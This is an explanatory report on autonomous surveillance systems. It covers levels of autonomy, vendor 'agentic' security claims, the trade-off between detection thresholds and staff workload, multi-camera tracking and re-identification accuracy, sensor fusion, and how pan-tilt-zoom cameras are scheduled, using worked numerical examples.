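# Surveillance systems that act on their own, and what happens when their alerts exceed staff capacity

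## What does it mean for a surveillance system to act on its own?

An autonomous surveillance system connects cameras and other sensors to software that interprets what they record and starts some actions without a person's request. These actions range from minor ones, such as turning a camera, to serious ones, such as sending a police patrol to an address. Most systems still involve a person at some point. The software sends an alert, which is a message prompting someone to look at or act on what it has detected. Alerts usually go to a control room, where staff watch feeds and respond.

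### From the fence to the guard

Suppose a thermal camera is covering the back fence of a warehouse at two in the morning. Its software detects a moving shape and classifies it as a person. A second camera, which can pan, tilt and zoom (a PTZ camera), turns toward the shape and zooms in. The software searches the door records for a badge swipe that would explain why someone is outside, and finds none. It checks the close-up to rule out a deer, then sends a picture and a location to a guard's screen. No person has started any of these steps. The guard then looks at the picture, agrees that it shows a stranger and calls the police.

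| Stage | What it means | Who started it at the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera or other sensor records the scene | No person |
| Detection | Software finds an object or event of a kind it looks for | No person |
| Tracking | Software follows the object over time, in one camera's view or across several | No person |
| Cross-checking | Software compares the detection with other sensors or records | No person |
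| Verification | Software or a person takes a closer look to see whether the detection is correct | No person |
| Alert | A message asks a person to look or act | No person |
| Escalation | The alert goes to someone with more authority or means to act | The guard |
| Response | Someone, or some device, acts at the scene | The police |

The camera pair in this story is an ordinary product. The manual for Perimeter Defender, software from the camera maker Axis, describes a fixed camera that sends a moving person's position to a paired PTZ camera, which then follows and zooms in on the person for as long as they stay in the fixed camera's view. The software stops tracking if the person stands still for a few seconds, and resumes if they move again in less than 15 seconds. The evidence for the door records is weaker because it comes from someone who sells such a platform. Jordan Hill, co-founder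 of the security software firm HiveWatch, writes in Security Technology's *Human and Tech Collaboration* that newer platforms compare a "door forced" signal with video, other sensors, the place and the time before they alert an operator.

Real systems skip or reorder stages. In many control rooms, a guard verifies alerts after they arrive. Some products instead verify them with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text.

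"No person started it" means that nobody made a request that night, though somebody chose where the thermal camera points and which shapes count, perhaps months earlier. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines autonomy as how far an AI agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from the agent's capability and from its agency, which depends on the tools it can use. A system that can work the door locks has more agency than one that can only send messages, even if both run unattended all night.

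### A scale of autonomy

Surveillance systems can be placed on a rough ladder:

0. **Recording only.** Cameras store video and people look at it afterwards, if at all.
1. **Alerting.** Software detects something and tells a person.
2. **Choosing its own views.** Software steers cameras, follows people or vehicles and opens feeds that nobody asked for.
3. **Sorting its own alerts.** Software checks what it has detected, closes some alerts unseen and passes on the rest.
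4. **Physical response.** Software speaks through a loudspeaker, locks a door or sends a patrol.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces ladders of this kind to the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, dates that list to 1978 and thinks it has done harm, because a single line from human control to computer control suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. Axis's camera software is a reasonable counterexample, since it can steer a PTZ camera to get a close-up automatically while still letting the operator take manual control.

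A second weakness of the ladder is that one system can be at several levels at once. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the ladder in 2000 by splitting automation into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The fence system is highly automatic in acquiring and analysing information but leaves acting to people. The ladder therefore works better for single actions than for whole products.

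Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The last two roles matter most on the top rung. A guard who must press "yes" before the doors lock is an approver, while one who only watches them lock is an observer. The locks and software are the same in both cases, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision rather than an automatic result of better software.

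Quite simple technology can therefore sit high on the ladder. A licence plate reader does little more than read characters and compare them with a hotlist, a list of plates that trigger an alert when a camera reads them. Yet CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a technology brief from a US centre that evaluates police equipment, notes that live alerts from plate readers and gunshot detectors can go straight to patrol officers without an analyst in the control room looking at them first.

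### From watched screens to "agentic" products

In the 1990s, closed-circuit television mostly consisted of cameras recording to tape. *A System for Video Surveillance and Monitoring* (Collins, Lipton and colleagues, 2000) describes shops that taped over their footage or archived it, and investigators who reviewed it after a robbery, too late to stop the crime. The paper notes that cameras had become cheap, but paying people to watch them was expensive.

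That arrangement is still in use. In October 2025, a camera filmed thieves taking crown jewels worth more than $100 million from the Louvre. Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward*, citing the official investigation, reports that the museum's control room had too few screens to show every live feed at once and that guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right one. The police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had left.

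Collins and his colleagues were reporting on the Video Surveillance and Monitoring programme, which Carnegie Mellon University and the Sarnoff Corporation ran from 1997 to 1999 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The aim was to let one operator monitor a large area, first of all a battlefield. By late 1999 the team had 14 cameras around the Carnegie Mellon campus. A computer for each camera or group of cameras reduced the video to short data packets giving each object's type, position and speed. The operator saw the objects as moving symbols on a map instead of having to watch two dozen screens.

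Two of the programme's methods are still used in today's products. In one, a wide-angle camera steered a second camera that zoomed in on a person. In the other, cameras handed a target on to each other, and in one demonstration they kept a single vehicle in view for about three minutes over roughly 400 metres. The operator still set the tasks by drawing a region on the map and choosing which objects and events there should trigger a response. By 1999, though, the system also monitored a parking lot unsupervised. Collins and colleagues report that the software classified objects correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, which is good for placing symbols on a map but would be much less acceptable if every mistake sent out a guard.

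Police forces reached the same point by starting with records. In July 2005, New York opened the first real-time crime centre, a police control room that combines many data sources to support officers during live incidents. It cost $11 million, according to The New York Sun's *Bloomberg, Kelly Announce Expansion of City’s Real Time Crime Center*. Cameras were a small part of it at first. Government Technology's *NYC Opens Real Time Crime Center* describes its main component as a data warehouse with billions of records, which about two dozen officers searched for detectives in the field. Police1 later counted several thousand public and private cameras in the New York system.

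CJTTEC gives two figures for the number of such centres in the United States, over 300 agencies from the centres' own national association and over 150 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Much of the work is still done by staff responding to other people's requests. The centre in Ogden, Utah, handled about 5,000 requests for information in 2023, most of them routine. But the software has also begun to take some actions without being asked. One widely used product, Axon's FususONE, can place a detected gunshot on the map and turn on the cameras within a set distance of it.

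Since 2025, vendors have gone further and sold "agentic" software, which plans and carries out a series of actions without instructions for each one. Ambient.ai, in *Agentic Physical Security*, defines it as a system that connects signals from cameras, doors and sensors, assesses the context and starts the response itself. Motorola Solutions promised in 2026 to turn passive monitoring into "autonomous, orchestrated response". The trade article *The rise of AI agents* describes hypothetical software that locks nearby doors, notifies the police and brings up the live feeds without human intervention.

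The same article quotes Florian Matusek, who directs AI strategy at the video software maker Genetec, as saying "we have yet to see actual applications." In *The New Real-Time Crime Center in an Age of Agentic AI*, Lindsey (2025), an executive at a company that sells camera systems, predicts loudspeaker warnings written for each situation but concedes that the technology is in its infancy.

Some of this is already on the market. Representatives of the camera company Verkada told Security Management that around 2023 it introduced a system that plays a recorded warning when it detects an intruder. They said a newer system, released in late 2025, can judge what to do if the intruder stays, compose a message that mentions, for example, the person's black backpack, and then trigger alarms or notify the police. The recorded warning follows a familiar kind of fixed rule. The judgement is new, but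 the company is the article's only source for that claim.

Security Business' *The Machine That Watches Everything* (2026) reports Ambient.ai's claim that its software automatically cleared 94 per cent of one customer's 240,000 alarms. That would leave 14,400 for people to review, which would save staff a lot of work. But some of the 225,600 cleared alarms may have been genuine, and the percentage doesn't show how many. Scylla's *AI Snake Oil Alert* argues that many "agentic" products are the old detection software under a new name. Scylla competes with Ambient.ai and so has an interest in making this argument, but it may be right.

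The documented functions are more modest. Manuals and the CJTTEC brief describe cameras that steer other cameras, radar that directs PTZ cameras, gunshots that switch on nearby feeds, and alerts sent directly to officers. These functions are specific enough for a buyer to test. They cover rungs one and two, and the simplest form of rung four, the recorded warning. So far, the evidence for software that assesses a scene and then chooses its own physical response comes mostly from the seller's description.

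### Thresholds, false alerts and missed events

Detection software gives each object a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the target. Whoever sets up the system chooses a detection threshold, which is the minimum score that triggers an alert. A false alert is one with no real event behind it, and a missed event is a real event that triggers no alert.

Two fractions describe the result. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that produce an alert:

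precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = correct alerts ÷ all real events

Suppose that 20 intruders climb a depot's fence in a year. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 12 | 18 |
| Missed events | 8 | 2 |
| False alerts | 18 | 162 |
| All alerts | 30 | 180 |
| Precision | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% | 18 ÷ 180 = 10% |
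| Recall | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |

Lowering the threshold cannot remove an alert. Every object that scored high enough before still does, and others now join it, so the number of alerts can only rise or stay the same, and so can recall. Precision usually falls, because the newcomers are the doubtful cases: the deer, the tarpaulin in the wind, the intruder half hidden by a van. In the table, six more intruders caught cost 144 more false alerts, or 24 for each. (Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common intruders are among everything that moves past the fence.)

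Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing an intruder and on who has to look at the other 24. A vendor that advertises only recall, or only a low number of false alerts, omits one of the two figures needed to judge it.

### Cheap watching, expensive judging

If one company monitors a thousand such depots and a guard needs three minutes to judge each alert, the high threshold creates 1,500 hours of work a year, less than one full-time job. The low threshold creates 9,000 hours, or about five jobs, assuming that alerts arrive evenly through the day and night, which they do not. If the company takes on another thousand depots, it can run the same program on more computers, but at the low threshold it needs another five people to judge the alerts.

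The central problem of such systems is that software can watch additional feeds at little extra cost, while each alert that reaches a person takes up some of that person's time, whether or not anything happened. Lindsey says that crime centres, built to manage many separate alarms, now face too many notifications for people to handle alone. He is selling a remedy, but the staffing figures support his complaint. The largest model centre in the CJTTEC brief has 24 line staff to cover 20 to 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Filling one seat round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people, so 24 staff can fill five or six seats, before allowing for illness and holidays.

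Miami's real-time crime centre was short of resources and assisted with 648 of the city's 24,059 violent crimes (about 3 per cent) over one study period.

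## How does the system join many feeds into one event?

Suppose a man walks through a depot at night. Camera 1 films him at the loading bay, and camera 2 films him in the yard, where their views overlap. Camera 3 films him in the car park a little later, after a stretch of path that no camera covers. If each feed were processed separately, the guard would get alerts about three different people. The guard needs one alert about one man, with the route he took. To produce it, the system has to match him from each camera to the next, and any of those matches can be wrong.

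### Following someone within one camera's view

Detection software examines each frame by itself and draws a box around every person it finds. At 30 frames a second, a man who stays in view for 20 seconds produces up to 600 separate boxes. A second program, the tracker, links each person's boxes into a track, which is a running record of where that person's box has been.

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes a tracker built from two familiar parts. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, predicts where each box will be in the next frame. A matching step then pairs the predictions with the new boxes. The tracker was about as accurate as the leading live trackers of the time and more than 20 times faster. Changing the detector, which draws the boxes, improved tracking by up to 18.9 per cent, so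 tracking depends heavily on the quality of the boxes.

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) describes a later version that stores eight numbers for each track. Four give the box's horizontal position, vertical position, height and proportions, and the other four give how fast each of these is changing. The prediction assumes constant speed, so if the box was at pixel 400 and has been moving 12 pixels a frame, its predicted position in the next frame is 412. A box that fits no existing track starts a new one. If a van hides the man for half a second, the predicted box keeps moving at his last speed and usually matches his position when he reappears. If he stops behind the van, the predicted box moves on past him, and the tracker may label him as a new person when he comes out.

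### Putting two cameras on one floor plan

Cameras 1 and 2 both see the man at the edge of the yard. To connect the two tracks, the software converts the pixel at his feet into a point on a shared floor plan. It does this with a fixed formula, called a homography, that depends on the camera's position, direction and lens. Working out those values is called calibration. The software uses his feet because they touch the ground, whereas the distance to a head at a given pixel depends on the person's height. If both cameras place somebody at the same spot at the same moment, the software can give both tracks one identity without using his appearance.

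Joining the feeds removes many duplicate detections. A demonstration screen in NVIDIA's *Optimize Processes for Large Spaces with the Multi-Camera Tracking Workflow* shows 34 detected objects in the camera feeds but only six different people. The joining is also quick. NVIDIA's *VSS Warehouse Blueprint*, the documentation for a warehouse monitoring system, gives typical delays of 59 to 138 milliseconds from video to analysis with four cameras.

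### Recognising someone after a gap

The camera views of the yard and the car park don't overlap, so the system has to recognise the man on camera 3 by his appearance, which is called re-identification. A neural network turns each cropped picture of a person into an appearance vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. Balasubramanian (2026) explains in *Person Re-ID in 2025* that training moves the vectors of the same person closer together and pushes those of different people apart. The software can then rank stored pictures by how close their vectors are to the vector of a new picture, with the closest being the most likely match.

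NVIDIA concludes that its tracking product fully maintains privacy because it uses appearance "rather than any personal biometric information." This overstates the protection, since an identity number that follows a man from room to room reveals where he went, and a single badge swipe can attach his name to it.

Ranking still produces a best guess when the man has left the site and there is no picture of him to find. A live system therefore needs a threshold for how close a match must be to count as the same person. If the threshold is too strict, the system treats the man as a second stranger when he appears in the car park and sends a second alert. If it is too loose, the system treats two men as one and never alerts the guard to the other.

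### New cameras, lower accuracy

Researchers usually report first-match accuracy, the share of searches in which the top-ranked picture shows the right person. Much of the testing uses two collections, Market-1501 and MSMT17. Market-1501 has pictures of 1,501 people from six cameras on a university campus. MSMT17 has pictures of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors, in different weather. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports first-match accuracy of 96.5 per cent on Market-1501 and 86.8 per cent on MSMT17.

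Those results come from models trained on other pictures from the same cameras. A customer's cameras will usually be new to the model. *DiffReID* (2026) gives results for both familiar and new cameras, and *MDA framework* (2026) compares methods that adapt a model using unlabelled pictures from the new site.

| Cameras in the test | Model learned from the same cameras | Model learned from the other collection | Model adapted with unlabelled pictures |
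|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 96.1% | 82.5% | about 93% |
| MSMT17 | 91.2% | 51.5% | about 60% |

The last column comes from different methods, so it shows only roughly how much adaptation can recover. Still, the fall is large, at 14 percentage points in one direction and 40 in the other. Training on a small, uniform network seems to prepare a system poorly for a big, varied one. Learning from several other collections at once barely helped *DiffReID*, which reached 52.6 per cent on MSMT17 that way.

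Balasubramanian, who works for the company MoiiAi, found a similar pattern across 11 models and nine collections. He used mean average precision, a stricter measure that depends on how near the top all of a person's pictures rank. The strongest surveillance model, CLIP-ReID, scored 66.2 per cent on its training cameras and between 7.9 and 58.3 per cent elsewhere. The lowest score came from photographs of celebrities, which look unlike most security footage, but the model scored only 38.6 per cent in an underground station.

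Matching is also less reliable when people change clothes. *Thinking Before Matching* reports a mean average precision of 92.5 per cent on Market-1501, but on a collection in which people change clothes, the best result in its comparison was only 46.2 per cent. If the man in the depot takes off his jacket between cameras 2 and 3, the system may well treat him as a different person.

### Ruling out impossible walks

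Time and camera layout can shorten the list of candidates before the software compares any clothes. *ReXCam* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 2,700 people passing eight cameras at Duke University. On average, only 1.9 of the seven other cameras received at least 5 per cent of the people leaving a given camera's view. Walking between cameras took 44.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10.3 seconds. Distance did not reliably predict where people went, since many went from camera 5 to cameras 2 and 6 but few went to 7 or 8, which were also close. Searching only the likely cameras at the likely times raised precision from 51 to 90 per cent and lowered recall by 1.6 per cent.

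A system can learn these travel times from its own matches. In *Unified Framework for Automated Person Re-identification and Camera Network Topology Inference* (2017), the system matches people between two cameras, counts how often each time gap occurs and checks for a clear peak. Noise can produce a peak even when hardly anyone moves between the two cameras. *Distance-based Camera Network Topology Inference for Person Re-identification* (2017) adds that travel-time models work poorly when people move at different speeds. This is a problem for security because an intruder who runs, or who hides behind a container for ten minutes, doesn't fit the usual pattern. ReXCam stores the footage it skips and, when it loses track of someone, searches that footage at high speed.

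In *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026) used the Market-1501 dataset to test how much timing adds to a good appearance model. Evidence about camera pairs and time gaps raised first-match accuracy from 94.3 to 97.6 per cent. In one run of 3,368 searches, a version that also penalised matches from the same camera corrected 140 first matches and made four correct ones wrong. One of those four errors occurred because a stranger passed another camera soon after the person being searched for. Fauzan and colleagues conclude that timing evidence ranks matches by how plausible they are and does not establish identity.

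In their training data, only about 1 in 600 pairs of pictures from different cameras showed the same person. A short time gap made a match roughly 20 to 30 times as likely, which raised the chance to about 3 to 5 per cent. Timing is therefore excellent for ruling out candidates, but the system also needs to compare appearance to pick the right one.

### Choosing the cheapest set of matches

The software combines the evidence by giving each possible match a score, with lower scores for better fits. *Online and Real-Time Tracking in a Surveillance Scenario* (2021) does this within one camera's view. Its score adds up how poorly two boxes overlap, how far apart they are and how different the people in them look, with a weight on each of the last two. The same approach works between cameras.

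In an invented example, persons A and B leave the view of camera 2 at 0 and 20 seconds. Two people, X and Y, appear on camera 3 at 50 and 62 seconds, and the walk normally takes 44 seconds. The mismatch score for each possible match is the difference in appearance plus 0.01 for every second by which the walk is longer or shorter than usual.

| | X, appears at 50 s | Y, appears at 62 s |
|---|---|---|
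| A, left at 0 s | 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30 | 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25 |
| B, left at 20 s | 0.46 + 0.14 = 0.60 | 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35 |

The cheapest single match is A with Y, at 0.25. But a program that took it would then have to match B with X, for a total of 0.85. Matching A with X and B with Y costs only 0.65. Finding the set of matches with the lowest total cost is known as an assignment problem. Two people on each side allow two possible sets, while ten allow 3,628,800, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the cheapest without trying them all. (Real systems also need a maximum cost, above which a person stays unmatched.)

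In this case, the system needs timing to choose the right set. On appearance alone, it would choose the wrong one by 0.53 to 0.57, perhaps because A and Y are wearing similar jackets.

### How errors build up along a route

A longer route needs more matches, and all of them have to be right. If each match is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance that *n* matches in a row are all correct is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

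0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.59

If each match is 95 per cent accurate, nearly a quarter of routes built from five matches contain a mistake, and at 90 per cent about two-fifths do. An early mistake is particularly bad because the system then follows the wrong person, possibly without another error, and the line on the guard's map looks just as convincing as a correct one.

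Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose the software always matches half of the people correctly, but matches the other half, such as warehouse staff in identical jackets, correctly only 90 per cent of the time. The average is still 95 per cent, and about 80 per cent of five-match routes are correct, slightly more than if errors were independent. However, all the mistakes fall on the second group.

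First-match accuracy can't go directly into this formula, because the Market-1501 test searches 15,913 pictures, whereas a live system with reliable travel times may have to choose between three people. Tests of complete tracking systems are more informative. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark with nearly 1,800 cameras, most of them simulated. It scores systems by HOTA, the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy, where association means keeping the same identity on the same object. A system with 90 per cent detection and 50 per cent association would score about 67.

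The winning team scored 81.2 in 2024, when the task was to track people's positions. The following year's challenge added forklifts and robots and required a three-dimensional box around each object, and the best score was 69.9. *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) reports that better placement of the boxes raised another team's score from 18.8 to 28.2. Both winners' methods could use later footage to settle earlier identities, which a live alert system cannot do. Wang and colleagues warn against reading a high score as proof that a system is ready for use.

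### Adding doors, plates, gunshots and calls

Police Magazine's *How Technology Powers Real Time Crime Centers* (2023), by an employee of the video software company Milestone Systems, lists many other streams that police control rooms combine, including gunshot sensors, plate readers, dispatch systems and criminal databases. Most of these contain no images to compare. Plate readings are easy to match because two cameras that read the same plate have probably seen the same car, unless the plate was misread or copied. For the rest, software generally has to rely on time and place. For example, a badge swipe at 02:10:05 presumably belongs to the person the door camera filmed at that second.

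Emergency calls and gunshots are less exact. Suppose a sensor places a shot at a street corner at 22:14:05, and the system links any event within 300 metres during the next two minutes. It would link a nearby caller who reports bangs at 22:15:30. It would also link a plate read 300 metres away at 22:14:50, since a car leaving the corner at 50 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in about 22 seconds. But if 600 cars an hour pass the plate reader, 20 will pass in those two minutes, and most or all will have nothing to do with the shot. The number of chance links is the rate of traffic multiplied by the length of the window.

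### When the clock or the map is wrong

NVIDIA's warehouse documentation advises users to synchronise time stamps across cameras. If one person enters a building every 30 seconds and the door's clock is 30 seconds out, the system will match each badge to the next or previous person in line and give everybody the wrong name. Between overlapping cameras, even a two-second error matters, because a man walking at 1.4 metres a second will appear in two places almost 3 metres apart.

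A clock error can also change the result of the two-by-two example. If camera 3 runs 20 seconds fast, it records X at 70 seconds and Y at 82. The correct set of matches now has a total penalty of 1.01 and the wrong set 0.97, so the system picks the wrong set. All four walks seem too long, and the time penalties add up to 0.44 for either set, so the choice depends only on how similar the jackets look. The system can accept a wider range of times as a precaution, but doubling the window also doubles the number of chance links.

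Location errors do similar damage. If a camera is 4 metres above the ground and the system has its tilt wrong by one degree, a man 20 metres away appears about 2 metres out of place on the floor plan, which is enough to put him where his colleague is standing. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) notes that minor calibration and synchronisation faults in real footage can degrade both positions and identities. Automatic calibration doesn't always solve the problem. In *Query on Multi-Camera Calibration Accuracy vs Unified ID Reassociation Stability in MV3DT*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the camera positions were still slightly wrong after trying two calibration tools.

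Larger mistakes can have simpler causes, such as an installer swapping the names of two cameras. A system that turns on the cameras nearest a gunshot will then show staff an empty street, and they may reasonably conclude that nothing happened.

### When a second sensor helps

Joining sensors can reduce the number of alerts or increase it, depending on the rule. Suppose a fence has a camera and a vibration sensor, and each gives a false signal in 1 per cent of five-minute periods and catches 90 per cent of intruders. Over 10,000 quiet periods, or about five weeks, independent errors would give these results:

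| Rule | False alerts | Intruders caught |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 90% |
| Both must agree | 1 | 81% |
| Either may trigger | 199 | 99% |

Requiring both sensors to agree before raising an alert removes almost all false alerts, but it increases the share of intruders missed from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. Letting either sensor raise an alert catches nearly every intruder but doubles the staff's work.

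Correct detections can also produce duplicate alerts. If each of the 34 objects in NVIDIA's demonstration had triggered an alert, staff would have received 34 alerts about six people. Plate readers can send repeated alerts when one car passes several of them, as in Oakland. Merging duplicates is one of the remedies considered later, but it depends on the same matching that produced the identities.

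The single false alert in the "both must agree" row depends heavily on the two sensors' false signals being independent. Suppose that 20 of each sensor's 100 false signals come from the same gusts of wind, which shake the fence and blow a tarpaulin past the camera. The sensors would then produce about 21 false alerts together instead of one. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still give 100 false signals.

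Shared causes are easy to overlook when the sensors seem different. Two cameras running the same detection model may both mistake a mannequin for a person. A gunshot sensor and three callers can be reacting to the same firework. If police have recovered a stolen car but nobody has removed it from the hotlist, five plate readers can read the plate correctly and send five alerts while the owner drives the car home.

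## How does the system choose where to point and zoom?

A camera covering the whole depot yard may show that a man is there but not what he is holding. If he is 1.8 metres tall and the picture covers 36 metres from top to bottom at his distance, he fills 5 per cent of its height. CPNI (2017), then the British government's centre for protecting critical sites, advises that an intruder should fill at least 10 per cent for human operators to detect him. At four times zoom, he fills 20 per cent. But the picture then covers a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height, so it shows one-sixteenth of the earlier scene, and at ten times zoom it shows one-hundredth. Nobody will see what happens in the rest of the yard unless another camera covers it. CPNI suggests using pan-tilt-zoom (PTZ) cameras mainly for tracking, as a supplement to fixed ones.

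### A wide camera that steers a close one

Usually, a fixed camera steers a PTZ camera, as at the warehouse fence. Engineers call this a master-slave system. *The Multi-Strand Graph for a PTZ Tracker* (2015) describes it as easier than working with PTZ cameras alone, because the fixed camera sees the whole region all the time. The fixed camera therefore still has the man in view if the PTZ camera loses him.

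The hard part is converting a position in the fixed camera's picture into a direction for the PTZ camera, because a pixel gives a direction from the fixed camera but no distance. Suppose the PTZ camera hangs 10 metres to one side of the fixed camera, and the man is straight ahead of the fixed one. If he is 20 metres away, the PTZ camera has to turn about 27 degrees to face him. If he is 40 metres away, it has to turn only 14. At high zoom its view is a few degrees wide, so if the system guesses the distance wrong, the camera misses him.

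*Unconstrained Biometric Recognition* (2020), a summary of one laboratory's research, explains that, for this reason, methods that only match points between the two pictures have no unique solution. More accurate methods measure depth with extra fixed cameras. The laboratory's own method needs only one fixed camera and works out people's positions in three dimensions from the geometry of the scene. The floor-plan conversion described earlier also supplies the distance if the ground is flat. *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera* (2020), a review of the field, describes another approach, which stores known PTZ settings in a look-up table and trains a neural network to fill in the settings between them.

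Axis sells software that avoids the problem by using radar, which measures distance directly. The installer marks the camera and two calibration points on a map. Axis recommends choosing a distant first point because a one-degree error amounts to 35 centimetres at 20 metres but 1.7 metres at 100. The radar doesn't measure height, so if the man climbs onto a loading platform, the camera may point below him.

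The PTZ camera's own view is also harder to place on a map, because the relationship between its picture and the ground changes whenever the camera turns or zooms. *Continuous Localization and Mapping of a Pan Tilt Zoom Camera* (2014) describes a system that continuously recalculates this relationship by matching the current view with stored pictures of the scene.

### Aiming at where the man will be

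A PTZ camera that aims at the man's last known position will always be late. The software takes time to process a frame and the motor takes time to turn, and he keeps walking. In *Evaluation of trackers for Pan-Tilt-Zoom Scenarios* (2017), Yucao Tang and Guillaume-Alexandre Bilodeau give three simple formulas for how far he will move in the meantime. Suppose he covered 1 metre in one second and 2 metres in the next, and the total delay is one second:

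| Assumption | Predicted movement |
|---|---|
| He keeps his latest speed | 2 × 1 = 2 m |
| He moves at the average of his last two speeds | (1 + 2) ÷ 2 × 1 = 1.5 m |
| He keeps accelerating | 2 × 1 + ½ × 1 × 1² = 2.5 m |

The last formula works best if he is breaking into a run. If he stops, all three formulas point the camera past him, and he will be at the very edge of a close-up 3 metres wide or outside it.

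Tang and Bilodeau also compared 19 tracking programs by simulating a PTZ camera inside 36 recorded spherical videos. With processing time included, the top-ranked program had the target out of view in 29 per cent of the frames it processed. Another program did reasonably well when the simulation ignored processing time, losing the target in 38 per cent of frames. With processing time included, it processed only 8 per cent of the frames and lost the target in 65 per cent of those. These programs are old, so the failure rates are out of date. But a slow program can still perform worse than a faster, less accurate one, which matters for the large models described below.

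The simulation left out network delay, which real installations have to deal with. If a PTZ camera swings back and forth past its target, Axis's troubleshooting advice recommends checking the network delay and lowering the camera's speed. If the camera spins, Axis recommends synchronising its clock with the radar's.

When the PTZ camera loses someone, the obvious remedy is to zoom out, by an amount that depends on how long ago it lost him. After two seconds, a person running at 5 metres a second could be anywhere within 10 metres of where the camera lost him, so the new view must be 20 metres wide to be sure to include him. If the search fails, the camera should return to a useful default view. Axis' *Configure Autotracking* recommends setting this up, since otherwise the camera may keep filming the place where it lost him.

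### Two cameras, three targets

When there are more targets than PTZ cameras, the system has to choose which targets to leave without a close-up. This is another assignment problem, but the software now looks for the highest total score. In this invented example, each view earns points for how much the camera is likely to show and how urgent the situation looks, plus one point for every 10 seconds since the last close-up.

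| | A: man trying car doors | B: van loading at night | C: person by the back fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Time since last close-up | 10 s = 1 | 20 s = 2 | 20 s = 2 |
| Expected information, camera 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected information, camera 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total, camera 1** | **10** | **7** | **4** |
| **Total, camera 2** | **9** | **9** | **5** |

The best assignment is camera 1 on A and camera 2 on B, for a total of 19. C goes unwatched.

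Suppose nothing else changes and the system decides again every 10 seconds. A and B have just had close-ups, so their waiting points fall to zero and their combined score drops to 16. C gains a point with each decision. After 20 seconds, switching camera 2 to C would also score 16, and after 30 seconds it would score 17, so the camera turns to C. By then C has gone 50 seconds without a close-up, which is long enough to cut through a fence. Without the waiting points, C would never get a close-up. C, the person by the fence, may be the only real intruder of the three, but the system can't detect that without a closer view.

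Researchers have given these systems different goals. *The Multi-Strand Graph for a PTZ Tracker* lists earlier methods that tried to film each person's face once, to film it as often as possible, or to move the cameras as little as possible. In *Dynamic Network Flow Optimization for Task Scheduling in PTZ Camera Surveillance Systems*, Merati and Castañón (2025) value a close-up more if several people fit into it, if the camera has a good angle and, above all, if those people are about to leave. For people about to leave, the main part of the value doubles with each place nearer the front of the queue. The system must also take at least one wide view of every area in each set period. This protects areas more firmly than waiting points do, because urgent targets cannot override it, however many there are.

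A simulation tested the method with three PTZ cameras and 400 pedestrians over 450 seconds. Each close-up took three seconds, including one second to move the camera. For comparison, the simulation also tested a master-slave system, in which a fixed wide-angle camera replaced one of the PTZ cameras.

| System | People missed, 400 pedestrians | People missed, 450 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed camera, two PTZ | 23.3% | 26.2% |
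| Three PTZ | 0.75% | 4.7% |
| Three PTZ, filming people in groups | 0.25% | 0.2% |

Most of the gap in the smaller test probably comes from the number of cameras. Two PTZ cameras can take 300 close-ups in 450 seconds, enough for 75 per cent of 400 people, which is close to the 76.6 per cent that the master-slave system filmed. Three cameras can take 450 close-ups, enough for all 400 people. The benefit of scheduling is clearer in the larger test, where filming people in groups reduced the misses from 4.7 to 0.2 per cent with the same cameras. The simulated pedestrians walked at constant speed across a flat space with no obstacles, so filming people in a real yard would be harder.

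Commercial rules can be much simpler. By default, Axis's radar software prioritizes staying with the same object, then limiting camera movement, then giving each object at least one camera. If there aren't enough cameras, it follows the closest object. This behavior is easy to predict, but a minor problem near the camera could keep it away from a serious one at the far fence. Axis recommends the software for sites with limited activity and advises against using it in crowded places such as train stations.

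### Letting a vision-language model move the view

The methods described so far need someone to specify in advance what makes a view valuable. A vision-language model can instead take a question in ordinary words and choose where to look for the answer.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Zoom, Understand*, did this with a real PTZ camera. Their model, EyeVLA, took a wide picture and a question, such as which brand a pen is, and produced one set of pan, tilt and zoom movements. In 50 indoor scenes not used in training, it got a clear, centred view of the target 96 per cent of the time. A general-purpose model asked for camera movements succeeded 12 per cent of the time. That rose to 70 per cent when the model only had to locate the object and a fixed formula calculated the movement. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in turning a location into a movement, which is the old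 calibration problem. A stationary pen is also a far easier target than a man crossing a yard.

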